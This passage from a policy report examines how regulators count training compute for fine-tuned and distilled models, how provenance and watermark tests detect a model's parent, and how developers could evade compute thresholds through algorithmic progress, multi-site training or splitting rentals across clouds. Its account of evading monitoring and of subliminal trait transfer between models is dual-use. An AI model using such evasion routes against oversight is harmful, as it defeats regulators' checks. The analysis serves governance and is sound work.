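The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, published narrower guidelines in 2024. It recommended that developers count only end-to-end training and exclude discarded branches and repeated calculations. It also wanted to let the method vary with context. Casper and colleagues object that this would let developers leave out a substantial part of their work. If a company trains ten versions of a model and releases the best, it needs the other nine to find out which is best.

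The Commission falls between the two. It counts discarded samples of private synthetic data, but it leaves out failed experiments and agrees with the Forum on repeated calculations, at least those done to save memory.

Casper and colleagues don't count the compute behind other people's open models, because records of how developers made those models are often too poor to give a reliable figure and because anyone can already download them. To stop a company from releasing a half-finished model and then leaving out its compute, they suggest still counting anything the same developer released recently, for example within six months. They also treat companies in a formal partnership as one developer, which would cover some of the chains of modifiers that the one-third test misses.

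This exclusion is awkward when the open model is already very capable. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that modest further training can substantially change such a model, and suggest that regulators may want a special rule for it. California's bill SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in September 2024, would have set a secondary threshold for further development of a model it already covered.

### The cost of DeepSeek-V3

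Casper and colleagues' main example is DeepSeek-V3. DeepSeek put the model's direct development costs at less than $6 million, but that figure left out the cost of training R1, the stronger DeepSeek reasoning model that V3 had learned from. Casper and colleagues conclude that the real cost was much higher. They argue that if the law allowed the same omission, developers would have a reason to move more of their work into exempt activities.

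They are right about the omission, but the teacher probably added less compute than they suggest. DeepSeek built R1 on V3's base model, so adding Epoch AI's totals for the two models, which gives 7.3 × 10^24 FLOP, counts the base model's pre-training twice. R1's additional training took about a fifth as much compute as V3. The teacher's may have taken even less, since DeepSeek released V3 before R1 and must have used an earlier version of R1 as the teacher.

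Abandoned runs and other experiments could have added more compute than the teacher model did. Outsiders can only guess how much, which is a good argument for itemised compute reports.

### The case for counting less

A small developer often cannot find out how much compute was used to train its teacher model. The owners of closed models rarely publish the figure, and an invoice for 20 billion tokens does not include it, so many developers would have to guess if a law required them to report it.

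Adding a teacher's full training compute to each student's total would also make the totals hard to interpret. If 100 companies distilled the hypothetical teacher, their reported totals would add up to more than 2 × 10^28 FLOP, although its owner trained it only once. A tiny spam filter trained on a few thousand of the teacher's answers would exceed California's threshold. Regulators would have to sort through many harmless models to find a few dangerous ones.

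The exemption for minor changes also limits the burden on modifiers, and the European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* presents it as part of a pragmatic approach. Most people who fine-tune a model do so for mundane purposes and could not afford the risk assessments that a frontier developer carries out.

These are good reasons not to add up the compute behind all of a model's ancestors, but a rule could still require a developer to name the base model and teacher. This would take an honest developer very little effort, and a regulator would then know which student models are worth testing.

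### One student under each rule

A single company can also train the base, the teacher and the same student itself, and keep all three private. The table compares that company with the small one. The dollar figures assume $2 per H100-hour and chips running at 40% of their rated speed.

| Rule | What it counts | Small company | One company does everything | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU systemic-risk test | Base, private synthetic data, final run | 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP | 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP |
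| EU one-third test | Final run | 4.2 × 10^21 FLOP | Does not apply | 2.1 × 10^24 FLOP |
| SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act | The developer's own original run and later training | 4.2 × 10^21 FLOP | 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP | 10^26 FLOP |
| 2025 RAISE bill, distillation clause | Compute cost of the student | About $6,000 | About $8.9 million | $5 million |
| Draft treaty, further training | Final run | 4.2 × 10^21 FLOP | 4.2 × 10^21 FLOP | 10^23 FLOP |
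| Casper and colleagues | Everything except other people's open resources | 4.5 × 10^22 FLOP | 2.1 × 10^26 FLOP | None |

Some of these entries depend on how a court would read the text. The row for SB 53 and the RAISE Act leaves out synthetic data, but including it would barely change the result. The row for the 2025 bill assumes that a base model counts toward the cost only if the developer paid for it. The treaty row assumes that the base model predates the treaty.

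None of the rules covers the small company's student model. Its total is lower under Casper and colleagues' principles than under the EU's rules, because the principles exclude the downloaded base model. For the single company's student, the principles give a total over 30 times the EU's, because they include the teacher model. New York's deleted clause would also have covered that student if it was smaller than the teacher and about as capable. Both students fall below the compute thresholds in the laws now in force or about to take effect.

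### What an auditor needs

An auditor cannot work out a model's total training compute from the finished weights alone, because they show the parameter count but not the number of training tokens. The auditor also needs the developer's records, preferably from several sources that would be hard to falsify together.

Casper and colleagues propose an itemised report that gives every activity, estimate and exemption. For the small company, it would list the base model it downloaded, the answers it bought, the five abandoned runs and the final run. The auditor can then check each item in two ways. One is the usual formula of 6 × parameters × tokens. The other uses the hardware:

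training compute = chips × seconds × peak speed per chip × utilisation

Utilisation is the share of peak speed that the chips reached. The European Commission accepts either method. Suppose the company used sixteen H100s at 40% utilisation. The final run would take just under eight days, and all six runs about 46. If the company reports only the final run but its cloud bills cover 46 days, the auditor knows to ask about the other 38.

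Training logs help explain such gaps because they record when each run started, how much data it processed and which weights it began from. Logs from the cloud company are better evidence than the developer's own. But if a developer used chips it never mentioned to the auditor, comparing the records it handed over would not reveal them.

The FLOP behind purchased answers are harder to estimate, since the teacher's owner may not disclose how many parameters the model has. The price is easier to check. At a hypothetical $10 per million tokens, 20 billion tokens would cost $200,000, more than 30 times the cost of the final training run. This supports Casper and colleagues' case for a separate cost threshold. The auditor can also compare the amount paid with the provider's sales records.

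A distiller that used false accounts or bought old conversations from a reseller is unlikely to disclose this in its report. An auditor who suspects it would have to look for signs of the teacher model in the student model.

### Rules for developers and for capabilities

A rule that applies to developers avoids some of this accounting. If a company is already supervised because of its teacher model, the regulator can also supervise its student models without deciding how much of the teacher's compute to count toward each. Casper and colleagues suggest regulating developers or whole families of models, partly because two fine-tuned versions of the same base model often behave alike, so separate duties for each would be redundant.

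American laws only partly cover derivative models. New York's 2025 bill identified large developers by how much they had spent on compute. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* explains that the amendment uses revenue instead. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* describes a 2026 federal draft that would also add a revenue threshold to the definition of a frontier developer. But under the New York law, even a large developer has to publish transparency reports only for its frontier models. The single company in the example would have to report on its teacher but not on the student, which was trained with far fewer than 10^26 operations.

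A broader rule could cover every capable model that such a company releases, but it would still not cover a small company that has little revenue and has spent almost nothing on compute.

A rule based on capabilities can cover both. For example, the European Commission can designate models below its compute threshold, either on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel. The developer can ask for a reassessment after six months.

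The standard for this is relative, however. The AI Act defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, and the Commission expects the standard to rise as models improve. A student model that stays several months behind the frontier might never meet it, even if it becomes more capable than models that qualified a year earlier. A fixed standard, such as the ability to help a novice make a biological weapon, would suit derivative models better.

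Capability rules also work only if the regulator knows that a model exists and can test it. Usually both conditions are met only after training, so the rules cannot prevent a developer from making the model. The Commission can order a developer to take a model off the European market, but nobody can recall open weights once they are released.

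## Testing whether one model derives from another

When a developer does not disclose a model's parent, an investigator can examine the model itself with a provenance test, a statistical test of whether one model derives from another. These tests are much better at detecting inherited weights than at detecting training on another model's outputs. A fine-tuned model keeps much of the structure of its parent's weights, while a distilled student may start from unrelated weights and learn only from its teacher's text.

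The choice of test depends on what the investigator can examine.

| Access | Example | What a test can compare |
|---|---|---|
| Both models' weights | Two open-weight models | The numbers inside the models |
| One model's weights and the suspect's answers | An open-weight model and a commercial service that may be running a version of it | The known model's probabilities and the suspect's text |
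| Answers from both | Two commercial services | How often the models answer alike |

A regulator that can order a developer to hand over its weights can run stronger tests than a rival company that can only buy access to the suspected model.

### What a p-value shows

Most provenance tests start from the assumption, called the null hypothesis, that the two models are independent. In tests that compare weights, "independent" means that the models' training began from separate random starting points. The p-value is the probability of a match at least as close as the observed one if the null hypothesis is true.

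A p-value is not the probability that the developer is innocent. Suppose a regulator tests 1,000 models, of which 20 derive from a certain parent, and the test finds all 20. If the regulator flags every model with a p-value below 0.05, it will also flag about 49 of the 980 independent models, so most of its accusations will be wrong. With a cut-off of 10^-5, the chance of even one false accusation is about 1%.

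A small p-value does not show which of two related models came first, whether both descend from a third, or how much capability one got from the other. Two models can also be related when the p-value is large, because the test may be too weak to detect the relationship.

### Comparing two sets of weights

Each layer of a language model contains thousands of hidden units, each of which computes one number. Their order is arbitrary because it comes from the random weights at the start of training. Fine-tuning usually changes the units only a little, so the seventh unit in a derivative still resembles the seventh unit in its parent.

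Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Independence Tests for Language Models*, turned this into an exact test. They pair the units of one model with the most similar units of the other, then measure whether the pairs have the same positions:

r = 1 − 6 × Σ d_i² / (h × (h² − 1))

Here h is the number of units and d_i is the difference in position between the two units in pair i. If every unit pairs with its counterpart, r is 1. If the models are independent, the pairing is random and r is usually close to 0. With five units, a perfect result would occur by chance once in 120 tries. Each layer tested in Llama 3.1-8B has 14,336 units, so a close match is very unlikely to occur by chance. The researchers convert r into a p-value and combine the results from all the layers.

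Researchers tried comparing weights on 21 public models with the same architecture, which gave 210 pairs, 69 of them related. The test identified every related pair, often with a p-value too small for the software to represent. Llemma, one of the derivatives, was trained on another 750 billion tokens, 37.5% of the amount used for its ancestor Llama 2. That exceeds the one-third of original compute at which the European Commission starts to treat a modifier as a provider. A weight comparison can therefore identify the parent of even a heavily modified model.

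The researchers also trained two models on the same data from different random starting points. Across four tests at four stages of training, only one of the 16 p-values was below 0.05, at 0.027. Chance alone would produce about that many, which is a good reason not to accuse anyone based on a single result at that level.

The exact test requires two models with the same architecture, and a developer can defeat it by disguising the weights. Zhu and colleagues therefore built a second test that first matches up the units of the two models. This test has no mathematical guarantee, but its results on the 141 independent pairs looked like ordinary p-values. It still detected the relationship after the researchers retrained individual layers from scratch. It can also compare parts of models, and identified the layers of Llama 3.1-8B that Meta had probably used to make the smaller Llama 3.2-3B.

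### The dispute over Pangu and Qwen

In July 2025, *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs* claimed that Huawei had built its Pangu Pro MoE model from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. Pangu is a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parts on each token, while Qwen2.5-14B is dense. The paper alleged that Huawei had used upcycling, in which a developer copies a dense model's layers into a mixture-of-experts model and continues training.

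As evidence, the paper reported that the two models' weights had similar distributions in the attention layers and in all three types of weights in the feed-forward layers. The distributions differed much more between Qwen2.5-14B and another Alibaba model, Qwen2-57B-A14B. The paper called it extremely unlikely that a dense model and a mixture-of-experts model would match in this way if they had been developed independently.

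Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab, which developed Pangu, denied that it had built the model by further training another company's model.

Similar distributions are weaker evidence than matching units, because two layers can contain the same range of large and small numbers in completely different places. Similar training methods might also produce similar distributions in independent models. To judge how unlikely the match was, an investigator would need to run the same comparison on many pairs of models known to be independent.

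Pangu and Qwen also divide text into tokens differently. The paper's explanation is a guess that Huawei gave the mismatched tokens new random weights. This is possible, but it adds an assumption to the accusation.

Zhu and colleagues' second test would be a better check of the claim, because it works across architectures and looks for corresponding units. But Huawei says in its documentation that it trained Pangu on 13 trillion tokens, about 17 times as many as were used in Llemma's further training. If Huawei did start from Qwen, the Llemma result doesn't show how much of the match would survive that much training. Huawei's training logs and earliest saved weights would be more convincing than either the similarity or the denial.

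### Comparing answers with unrelated models

An investigator who lacks the suspect model's weights can compare its answers with those of a possible parent. Deciding how much agreement is suspicious is difficult because most language models give the same answer to many questions. Zhu and colleagues found that the predictions of CodeLlama, which derives from Llama 2, differed more from Llama 2's than those of two independently trained models did.

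Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025), in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, used control models to set the standard. They give the suspect, the possible parent and a group of unrelated models the same prompts, and calculate how often each one produces the same next token as the suspect:

agreement = prompts with the same next token / all prompts

The suspect counts as a derivative only if it agrees significantly more with the possible parent than with every control. Suppose it agrees with the parent on 50% of prompts and with the closest control on 42%. The p-value for this difference is about 0.13 with 100 prompts, which is unconvincing, and about 0.0002 with 1,000. The test also corrects for the number of comparisons, because using many controls creates more opportunities for a chance result.

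The study covered more than 600 models from Hugging Face, with 30 million to 4 billion parameters. Using 3,000 prompts, the test found 80 to 90% of all derivatives, and 90 to 95% of the models it flagged were derivatives matched to the right parent. In the larger of the study's two collections, 383 of the 531 models were known derivatives, so a regulator testing mostly models that aren't derivatives should expect a larger share of the flagged models to be false positives.

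Using more prompts helped the test find more derivatives but also made it sensitive to similarities unrelated to descent. The choice of control models mattered even more. If the controls are general chatbots, for instance, two independent medical models may look related because both can answer medical questions. With only four randomly chosen controls, fewer than 10% of the test's positive results in the larger collection were correct.

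Nikolić and colleagues did better when they named a possible parent in advance. Almost all the accusations were then correct, because the test could make a false one only by picking that specific model by mistake. They did not try the test against developers who deliberately alter a model's answers to hide its parent.

An investigator who has the parent's weights can choose more revealing prompts. *Stemma* (2026) uses the parent's internal scores to construct the prompts and needs only text answers from the suspect model. It assumes that nobody has adapted the suspect to defeat the test.

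### Traces of training order

The parent model's training records can provide better evidence of derivation than similarities between the two models' answers. Developers usually shuffle their training data, and models memorize examples seen late in training slightly better than earlier ones. A derivative therefore inherits a faint trace of its parent's data order, which an independent model should not show even if it trained on the same documents.

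Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*, measure the correlation between an example's position in the parent's training and the probability that the suspect gives to its text. If the correlation is r and the number of examples is n, the test statistic is approximately:

t ≈ r × √n

The correlation is usually between 0.001 and 0.1. With a correlation of 0.01, 10,000 examples give a t-statistic of 1 and a p-value of about 0.16, while a million give a t-statistic of 10 and a p-value below 10^-20.

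The researchers tested over 40 derivatives of Pythia and OLMo, two families of models with public training data, and got p-values of about 10^-8 or lower in all but six cases. Three of the weakest results came from small models that had become much worse at predicting the original data, so the evidence of their origin had weakened as they lost some of the parent's ability. The test also suggested that a version of Pythia widely used in research was trained on a different dataset from the one in its documentation.

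Unlike a comparison of answers, this test gives an exact p-value without control models. It also works with text answers, since an investigator can estimate the probabilities from them. But it requires the parent's training data in the original order, which most developers keep secret for commercial or copyright reasons. Kuditipudi and colleagues suggest that developers could disclose the order of a small part of the data, such as the Wikipedia articles. A regulator could ask for this disclosure before a powerful open-weight model is released, when the developer still has the records.

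### Why distillation is harder to prove

Zhu and colleagues' test classifies a distilled student as independent of its teacher if the two started from separate random weights. This is correct for what they measure, but it means a developer could train a model on millions of a rival's answers and still pass the test.

An investigator might instead look for the teacher's habits in the student. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues described one way a model can pick up such habits, which they called subliminal learning. They told a teacher model to love cats and had it continue sequences of numbers. A student trained only on those numbers became more likely to name cats as its favourite animal. The effect appeared mainly when the student and teacher started from the same model.

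A shared quirk may therefore be stronger evidence of a common base model than of distillation. A student with a different base can learn valuable skills from a teacher without picking up its unrelated traits. Reading the training data would not help much either, since the numbers in it contained nothing about cats.

The effect is also unreliable between models with the same base. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) found it in students trained with LoRA, which trains small additions to the weights, but not in students trained by updating all the weights. The effect also depended on the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before a conversation. One student mentioned wolves in 50% of its answers with the system prompt used in its training, but in only 13% without a system prompt.

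A model calling itself ChatGPT or Claude is also weak evidence of distillation. The web is full of copied conversations in which models give their names, and a developer can collect these without using the models themselves. Sander, Fernandez and colleagues (2024), in *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive*, point out that people paid to write training examples sometimes use ChatGPT. Developers can also train a model to give any name, so a model that gives its own name may still have been distilled from another.

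### Watermarks that students learn

A teacher model's owner can make distillation easier to prove by watermarking the teacher's answers. In a common method, a secret key and the last few tokens select part of the vocabulary, called the green list. The teacher produces green tokens slightly more often than it otherwise would. Readers don't notice the difference, but anyone with the key can count the green tokens. A student model trained on this text picks up a weak version of the same bias.

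If the green list always contains a quarter of the vocabulary, an unrelated student should choose a green token about a quarter of the time:

z = (green tokens − N / 4) / √(3N / 16)

N is the number of tokens the investigator counts. Out of 10,000 tokens, about 2,500 should be green. If 2,700 are green, z is 4.6 and the p-value is about 2 in a million.

Sander and colleagues used one Llama model, the teacher, to generate 100,000 instructions and answers, then trained another, the student, on them. They varied the share of the data that carried the watermark. The results depended on whether the investigator could see the student's probabilities and whether the teacher's owner knew which answers the student had trained on.

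| Access to the student | Owner knows the answers used | Owner does not know |
|---|---|---|
| Probabilities | 1% marked data, p below 10^-30 | 5% marked data, p below 10^-5 |
| Text answers only | 1% marked data, p below 10^-10 | About 10% marked data, p below 10^-5 |

The right-hand column is more realistic when a developer uses false accounts or buys old conversations. The text-only test required asking the student model about 10,000 questions, which a company or regulator could afford.

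The trace weakened when the researchers trained the student again on human-written text. With 10% marked data, the p-value rose from about 10^-15 to 10^-8. The trace was also harder to detect when the watermark depended on more of the preceding tokens, or when the test used a different language from the training data.

The researchers' most useful warning is that watermarked text in the test prompts can cause false positives, because the student can repeat it in its answers. Until they excluded these repetitions, students that had never trained on watermarked text produced average p-values below 10^-30. Even an extremely small p-value is reliable only if the test's assumptions hold.

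Later experiments cover methods closer to current practice. *TextSeal* (2026) found that three kinds of watermark all passed from a teacher's reasoning traces to its students. *Watermark Basins* (2026) tested students with 24 different architectures, the largest with 8.2 billion parameters. In a separate comparison of four teachers with 8 to 120 billion parameters, it detected 96 to 100% of the students without access to their weights, but it used a cut-off of 0.05, which would also flag about one in 20 unrelated models. *Antidistillation Fingerprinting* (2026) designs its marks so that students will learn them. In tests on mathematics, dialogue and code, these marks gave a better balance between detection and text quality than earlier watermarks.

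None of this helps if the teacher's owner did not watermark its answers. Watermarks of this kind also don't suit open-weight teachers, because whoever runs the model controls how it chooses tokens. A watermark can show that a student trained on a teacher's text, but not how the student's developer got that text, some of which could have come from ordinary web pages.

The accuser could also abuse the test, since it usually holds the key. A company that tried 1,000 keys on an unrelated model would expect one of them to give a p-value below 0.001 by chance. An accuser could make its evidence more credible by depositing its key with a regulator before anyone tests the suspected model.

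### Tests for distillation without a watermark

An investigator can sometimes detect distillation even if the teacher's owner did not mark the answers. Sander and colleagues managed it, but only when the owner knew exactly which answers the student had trained on and could see the student's probabilities. Rawat, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs*, need no record of those answers, because they compare the suspect with an earlier version of itself. They collect text from several possible teachers and calculate how much better the suspect predicts each teacher's text than the earlier version did:

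score = earlier version's loss − suspect's loss

Suppose the loss on one teacher's text fell from 1.2 to 0.9, and the loss on another's fell from 1.1 to 1.0. The scores are 0.3 and 0.1, which points to the first teacher. The method compares the suspect with its earlier version because some text is easy for every model to predict. In the paper's experiments, tests that used only the suspect's predictions identified none of GPT-OSS-120B's students, while the new method identified all of them.

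The researchers trained 24 students and kept the 19 that had improved on their base models. For all 19, the real teacher ranked first far more often than chance would predict. But each student learned from only one teacher, in the last stage of training, whereas developers often mix data from several models and then apply reinforcement learning. The method also needs an earlier version of the suspect model that did not learn from the same teacher, and the suspect model's probabilities, which a closed service may not provide.

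The method ranked DeepSeek's R1 as the closest match, among the candidates, to QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from Alibaba. Rawat and colleagues present this as evidence of possible distillation but warn that candidate teachers may have been trained on one another's outputs. R1 might still score highest if both it and QwQ had been trained on the outputs of a third model outside the list. One member of the team works at OpenAI, which has accused Chinese competitors of distillation, so an independent replication would be useful.

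*Fingerprinting Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) proposes a test that needs only the suspect model's text. The possible teacher model scores the suspect's answers, and the investigator checks whether the scores show a closer fit than those for independent models' answers. *A Preliminary Study of LLM Distillation Inference* (2026) trains two groups of comparison models, one on the teacher's answers and one on other correct answers, then checks which group the suspect resembles. The two groups separated completely in the paper's experiment. But an investigator would have to guess how the developer trained the suspect model, and a poor guess would make both groups poor comparisons.

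### How much proof a regulator needs

A regulator can reasonably act on weaker evidence when the consequences are small. Unusual agreement between two models' answers is enough to justify asking a developer for its training records. A fine or a ban should require much stronger evidence, preferably an exact test that the regulator chose in advance and that a group with no stake in the result has repeated. Training logs and early saved weights can then confirm or refute the finding.

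Proof of inherited weights can change a model's legal status. Suppose a developer reports 4 × 10^24 FLOP for a model that it claims to have trained from scratch, and a test shows that it started from the 70-billion-parameter model in the earlier examples. The European Commission's rules would then add the base model's compute:

4 × 10^24 + 6.3 × 10^24 = 1.03 × 10^25 FLOP

This is just above the EU's threshold. Proof of distillation would usually change the total much less, since the Commission does not count the compute used to train the teacher model. Such proof would be more useful for enforcing a contract or supporting sanctions.

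### When there is no model to test

All of these methods require a suspect model to test. If a company sells access to its model, investigators can at least query it, but a covert project has no reason to make its model's weights or outputs public.

Text that a hidden model has produced could provide some evidence. Kuditipudi and colleagues looked for traces of the order of a parent's training data in text alone. One method needed several hundred thousand tokens, far more than a few social media posts contain. Another needed only a few hundred, but it required retraining copies of the parent on reshuffled data. In small experiments, this second method stopped working once the suspect had trained further on just 1% as many documents as its parent had.

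Someone would still have to find the text and suspect where it came from. A covert project that uses its model only for its own research might never release any text.

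## Separate training below the threshold or across many sites

A developer who trains a model from scratch has to supply all the training compute, and a large run is hard to hide. But training methods improve, so the same capability takes less compute each year, and a developer who waits can eventually fit the run below a fixed threshold. A developer can also train sooner by spreading a large run over many sites or cloud companies, so that nobody outside the project sees all of it.

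### How quickly a capability falls below a fixed threshold

Researchers express the improvement as a yearly factor, g. If g is 3, a developer needs only a third as much compute as a year earlier to reach the same capability. The time it takes for the required compute to fall by a factor R is:

years = log R / log g

California's threshold of 10^26 FLOP is ten times the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP. If the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of g = 3 each year, a capability that first takes 10^26 FLOP will take 10^25 FLOP after log 10 / log 3 = 2.1 years.

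Estimates of g differ widely. The standard estimate comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), which covers pre-training between 2012 and 2023. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) places 179 models and 38 tests on a single capability scale, then separates the effect of better methods from that of larger training runs.

The highest estimates come from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which also published the draft treaty. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) finds the least compute any model used to reach each of a series of scores on the Artificial Analysis index, then measures how fast that minimum fell between 2023 and 2025. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* reviews the competing figures and offers a best guess for all stages of training.

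| Estimate | What it covers | Yearly reduction in compute | Time from 10^26 to 10^25 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | Pre-training, 2012–2023 | About 3-fold | 2.1 years |
| Ho and colleagues | Scores on many tests | About 6-fold | 1.3 years |
| Epoch AI | All training, best guess | About 10-fold | 1 year |
| MIRI, median | Catch-up, 2023–2025 | 16-fold | 10 months |
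| MIRI, weighted average | Catch-up, 2023–2025 | About 60-fold | 7 months |

None of these figures is precise. Ho and colleagues' main estimate depends on 12 of Meta's Llama models, which they used to work out how much extra compute alone improves capability. A simpler method gave them a median of about tenfold, with individual results from 2 to 400. MIRI's results for individual score levels range from about 2 to 30,000, and the post's final estimate is twentyfold, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2 and 200. Epoch AI's estimate has an 80% range of 2 to 50, and its author says the guess might change from day to day.

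MIRI's figures are higher partly because they measure catch-up, meaning how fast the training compute needed to reach a capability falls once somebody has shown that it is possible. Later developers may distil the first model, copy its methods, or let their own model reason for longer. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gives the example of two Alibaba models released seven and a half months apart. The newer one scored higher with about a tenth of the training compute, but its answers were so long that it cost more to run.

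One critic of the post objected that newer models are more likely to be tuned to the tests and that the results vary too much for the method to be reliable. But the critic also expected the compute needed to match one DeepSeek model to fall about thirteenfold within a year, so the disagreement is smaller than the spread of the estimates suggests.

A developer without a teacher model can't use every shortcut that MIRI counts, so the lower rates may be a better guide to independent training. It is unclear how much lower the rate is without a teacher. Ho and colleagues excluded known distilled models from their main estimate, but got similar results when they included them.

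Even the slowest rate in the table is fast compared with legislation. At threefold a year, a capability that needed 10^26 FLOP when California's law took effect would need less than 10^25 by early 2028. Chips also deliver about 1.3 times as much computation per dollar each year, which adds to the effect. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) calculates that a training job that needs 10,000 H100s would need only about 1,000 two years later, and concludes that inspectors would have to monitor a growing amount of compute to keep detecting the same capability.

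### Small experiments and large runs

Thresholds become less effective in this way only if somebody keeps finding better training methods. If that research needed large clusters, a monitor could at least see where it was happening.

Much algorithmic research has not needed large clusters. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, catalogued 36 pre-training innovations behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 and calculated from the original papers how much compute each one took. About half would have been possible with no more than 8 H100s. *Attention Is All You Need*, which introduced the Transformer design behind today's language models, used about 4 × 10^19 FLOP for all its experiments. Sixteen H100s at full rated speed could do that in 42 minutes.

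A quarter of the innovations took almost no computation to develop, because they were faster ways of doing the same mathematics and needed only short tests. Some of those tests still required a lot of hardware. Testing one method for dividing a model among many chips took the equivalent of about 50 H100s.

Total compute grew by about 2.5 times a year among innovations that used a significant amount of it, and the hardware used for innovations in general grew by about 2.1 times a year. If this continues, the median innovation in 2028 will take about 1,000 H100s, far more than the draft treaty allows to go unregistered.

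Barnett's figures cover only published experiments. They leave out failed attempts and later work to confirm that an idea works in larger models, so the real totals were higher. But researchers with less hardware would probably have used it more carefully.

Discovering a method is also different from benefiting from it. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to explain an earlier estimate that better algorithms had made pre-training 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. They removed well-known improvements from small models and measured how much more compute the models then needed. The improvements they tested together gave less than a tenfold gain, and they estimated that others in the literature would contribute less than another factor of ten.

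Gundlach and colleagues found much of the missing gain when they compared training runs of different sizes. LSTMs, the design that came before Transformers, needed about 8 times as much compute as Transformers to reach a fairly high prediction error, but 29 times as much to reach a lower one. The Transformer's advantage therefore grows with the size of the run. Developers also learned to divide compute better between model size and training data, which matters more in larger runs. The researchers attribute 88% of the gain they could reconstruct, measured on a logarithmic scale, to this improvement and the switch from LSTMs to Transformers. They conclude that developers with a lot of compute have benefited most from better algorithms.

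This depends on a long extrapolation. The largest model in their scaling experiments had 29 million parameters, and Epoch AI points out that they projected the results over about five orders of magnitude, to 10^23 FLOP. The experiments also did not measure the effects of better data or post-training. Epoch AI thinks better data may account for most of the recent progress, since capabilities kept improving last year without much growth in training compute.

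Barnett's and Gundlach's findings are compatible. The Transformer, which illustrates both, took little compute to invent, but a developer needed a large run to get its full benefit. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) considers a ban on research and says he knows of no mechanism that could reliably find every cluster of about 8 H100s in the world. But AI developers report that many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, and the larger tests are easier to detect. A University of Chicago review, described in Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, found that the most important advances needed large amounts of compute to develop as well as to validate.

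This helps low thresholds more than high ones. Someone limited to 10^22 FLOP gains little from methods that help only in large runs, so the yearly rates in the table probably overstate how fast frontier capabilities will reach very small clusters. A developer who lawfully trains with 8 × 10^24 FLOP, just below the EU's threshold, is still doing a huge run and probably gets most of the benefit of these methods.

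### One run across many sites

Developers normally train a large model on thousands of chips in one place, because the chips have to exchange results constantly. In one common arrangement, each group of chips trains its own copy of the model on a different part of the data, and the groups combine their changes after every step. In low-communication training, the groups take many steps before combining their changes, and they often compress what they send. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) reports that such methods often reduce communication by a factor of up to 500, which could make training possible over ordinary internet connections.

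Kryś and colleagues use "distributed" for a training run that one organisation coordinates across distant sites, and "decentralised" for one that a community carries out with no central coordinator. Splitting a run across sites is not suspicious in itself. Leading companies already train across several data centres, as OpenAI did for GPT-4.5 and Google did for Gemini 1.5, partly because it is hard to get enough electricity in one place.

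The public runs over the internet are much smaller. By mid-2025, start-ups such as Prime Intellect and Nous Research had trained models with about 10 billion parameters on chips on different continents, though these models did worse on tests than others of similar size. The largest published low-communication run by spring 2026 was Covenant-72B, with 72.7 billion parameters and 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP. It performed about as well as the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, which Meta released in 2023.

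Covenant-72B used about half the compute at which the draft treaty would ban a training run, and about a twentieth of the EU's threshold. Epoch AI's speculative estimate of the compute used to train Grok 4 is about 1,000 times the figure for Covenant-72B.

Rahman (2026) concludes from simulations in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* that a well-funded developer could exceed the thresholds set by the EU, California and the draft treaty without using any site large enough to need registration. The simulations extrapolate from experiments with at most 16 billion parameters and 16 copies of the model. Covenant-72B, which came out after Rahman first built the simulator, did better than several of the simulator's assumptions, but it is still far below the scale of the largest simulated runs. Rahman considers the general conclusion robust but the exact numbers above 10^26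 FLOP very uncertain.

A split run also produces a weaker model than an ordinary run with the same total compute. The copies of the model drift apart between exchanges, and each small site can hold only a model of limited size, so the developer may have to train a model that is too small on too much text. Rahman estimates that the cheapest split run to reach 10^26 FLOP would produce a model about as good as one from a well-planned ordinary run of 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP. The split run would also need tens of trillions of tokens of good text, more than developers have collected from the open web.

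Splitting a training run changes only the chance that somebody notices it, not the developer's legal duties. The European Commission counts compute cumulatively, and the draft treaty treats chips that work together over a network as one cluster.

### What cloud companies can notice

A developer who rents chips can divide the work among several cloud companies. Kryś and colleagues call this compute structuring, after the practice of splitting bank transactions into amounts too small to report.

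Suppose a developer trains the 70-billion-parameter model from the earlier examples in equal parts at four cloud companies. Each company supplies about 1.6 × 10^24 FLOP, or 16% of the EU's threshold, and the whole run uses 63%. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes a proposal for cloud companies to add up each customer's chip-hours and raise a warning when the total reaches a set fraction of a threshold, without looking at the customer's data or code. With a warning level of 50%, no single company's total would trigger a warning. The combined total would, if the companies shared their figures and knew that the same customer was behind all four accounts.

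Identity checks on customers are therefore most useful when they cover a company's real owners and when cloud companies share the results. Kryś and colleagues think that how much data rented clusters exchange, and with which addresses, could also reveal a split training run. But they expect this to be difficult without shared records, and in 2025 they judged that work on customer checks and workload monitoring was moving too slowly.

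Cloud companies can also try to recognise training from a cluster's power use, network traffic and chip activity. Classifiers have identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten types of model, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*. That figure comes from customers who were not trying to hide anything, and nobody has systematically tested the classifiers against deliberate concealment. Accuracy also falls when a training run is spread over several companies.

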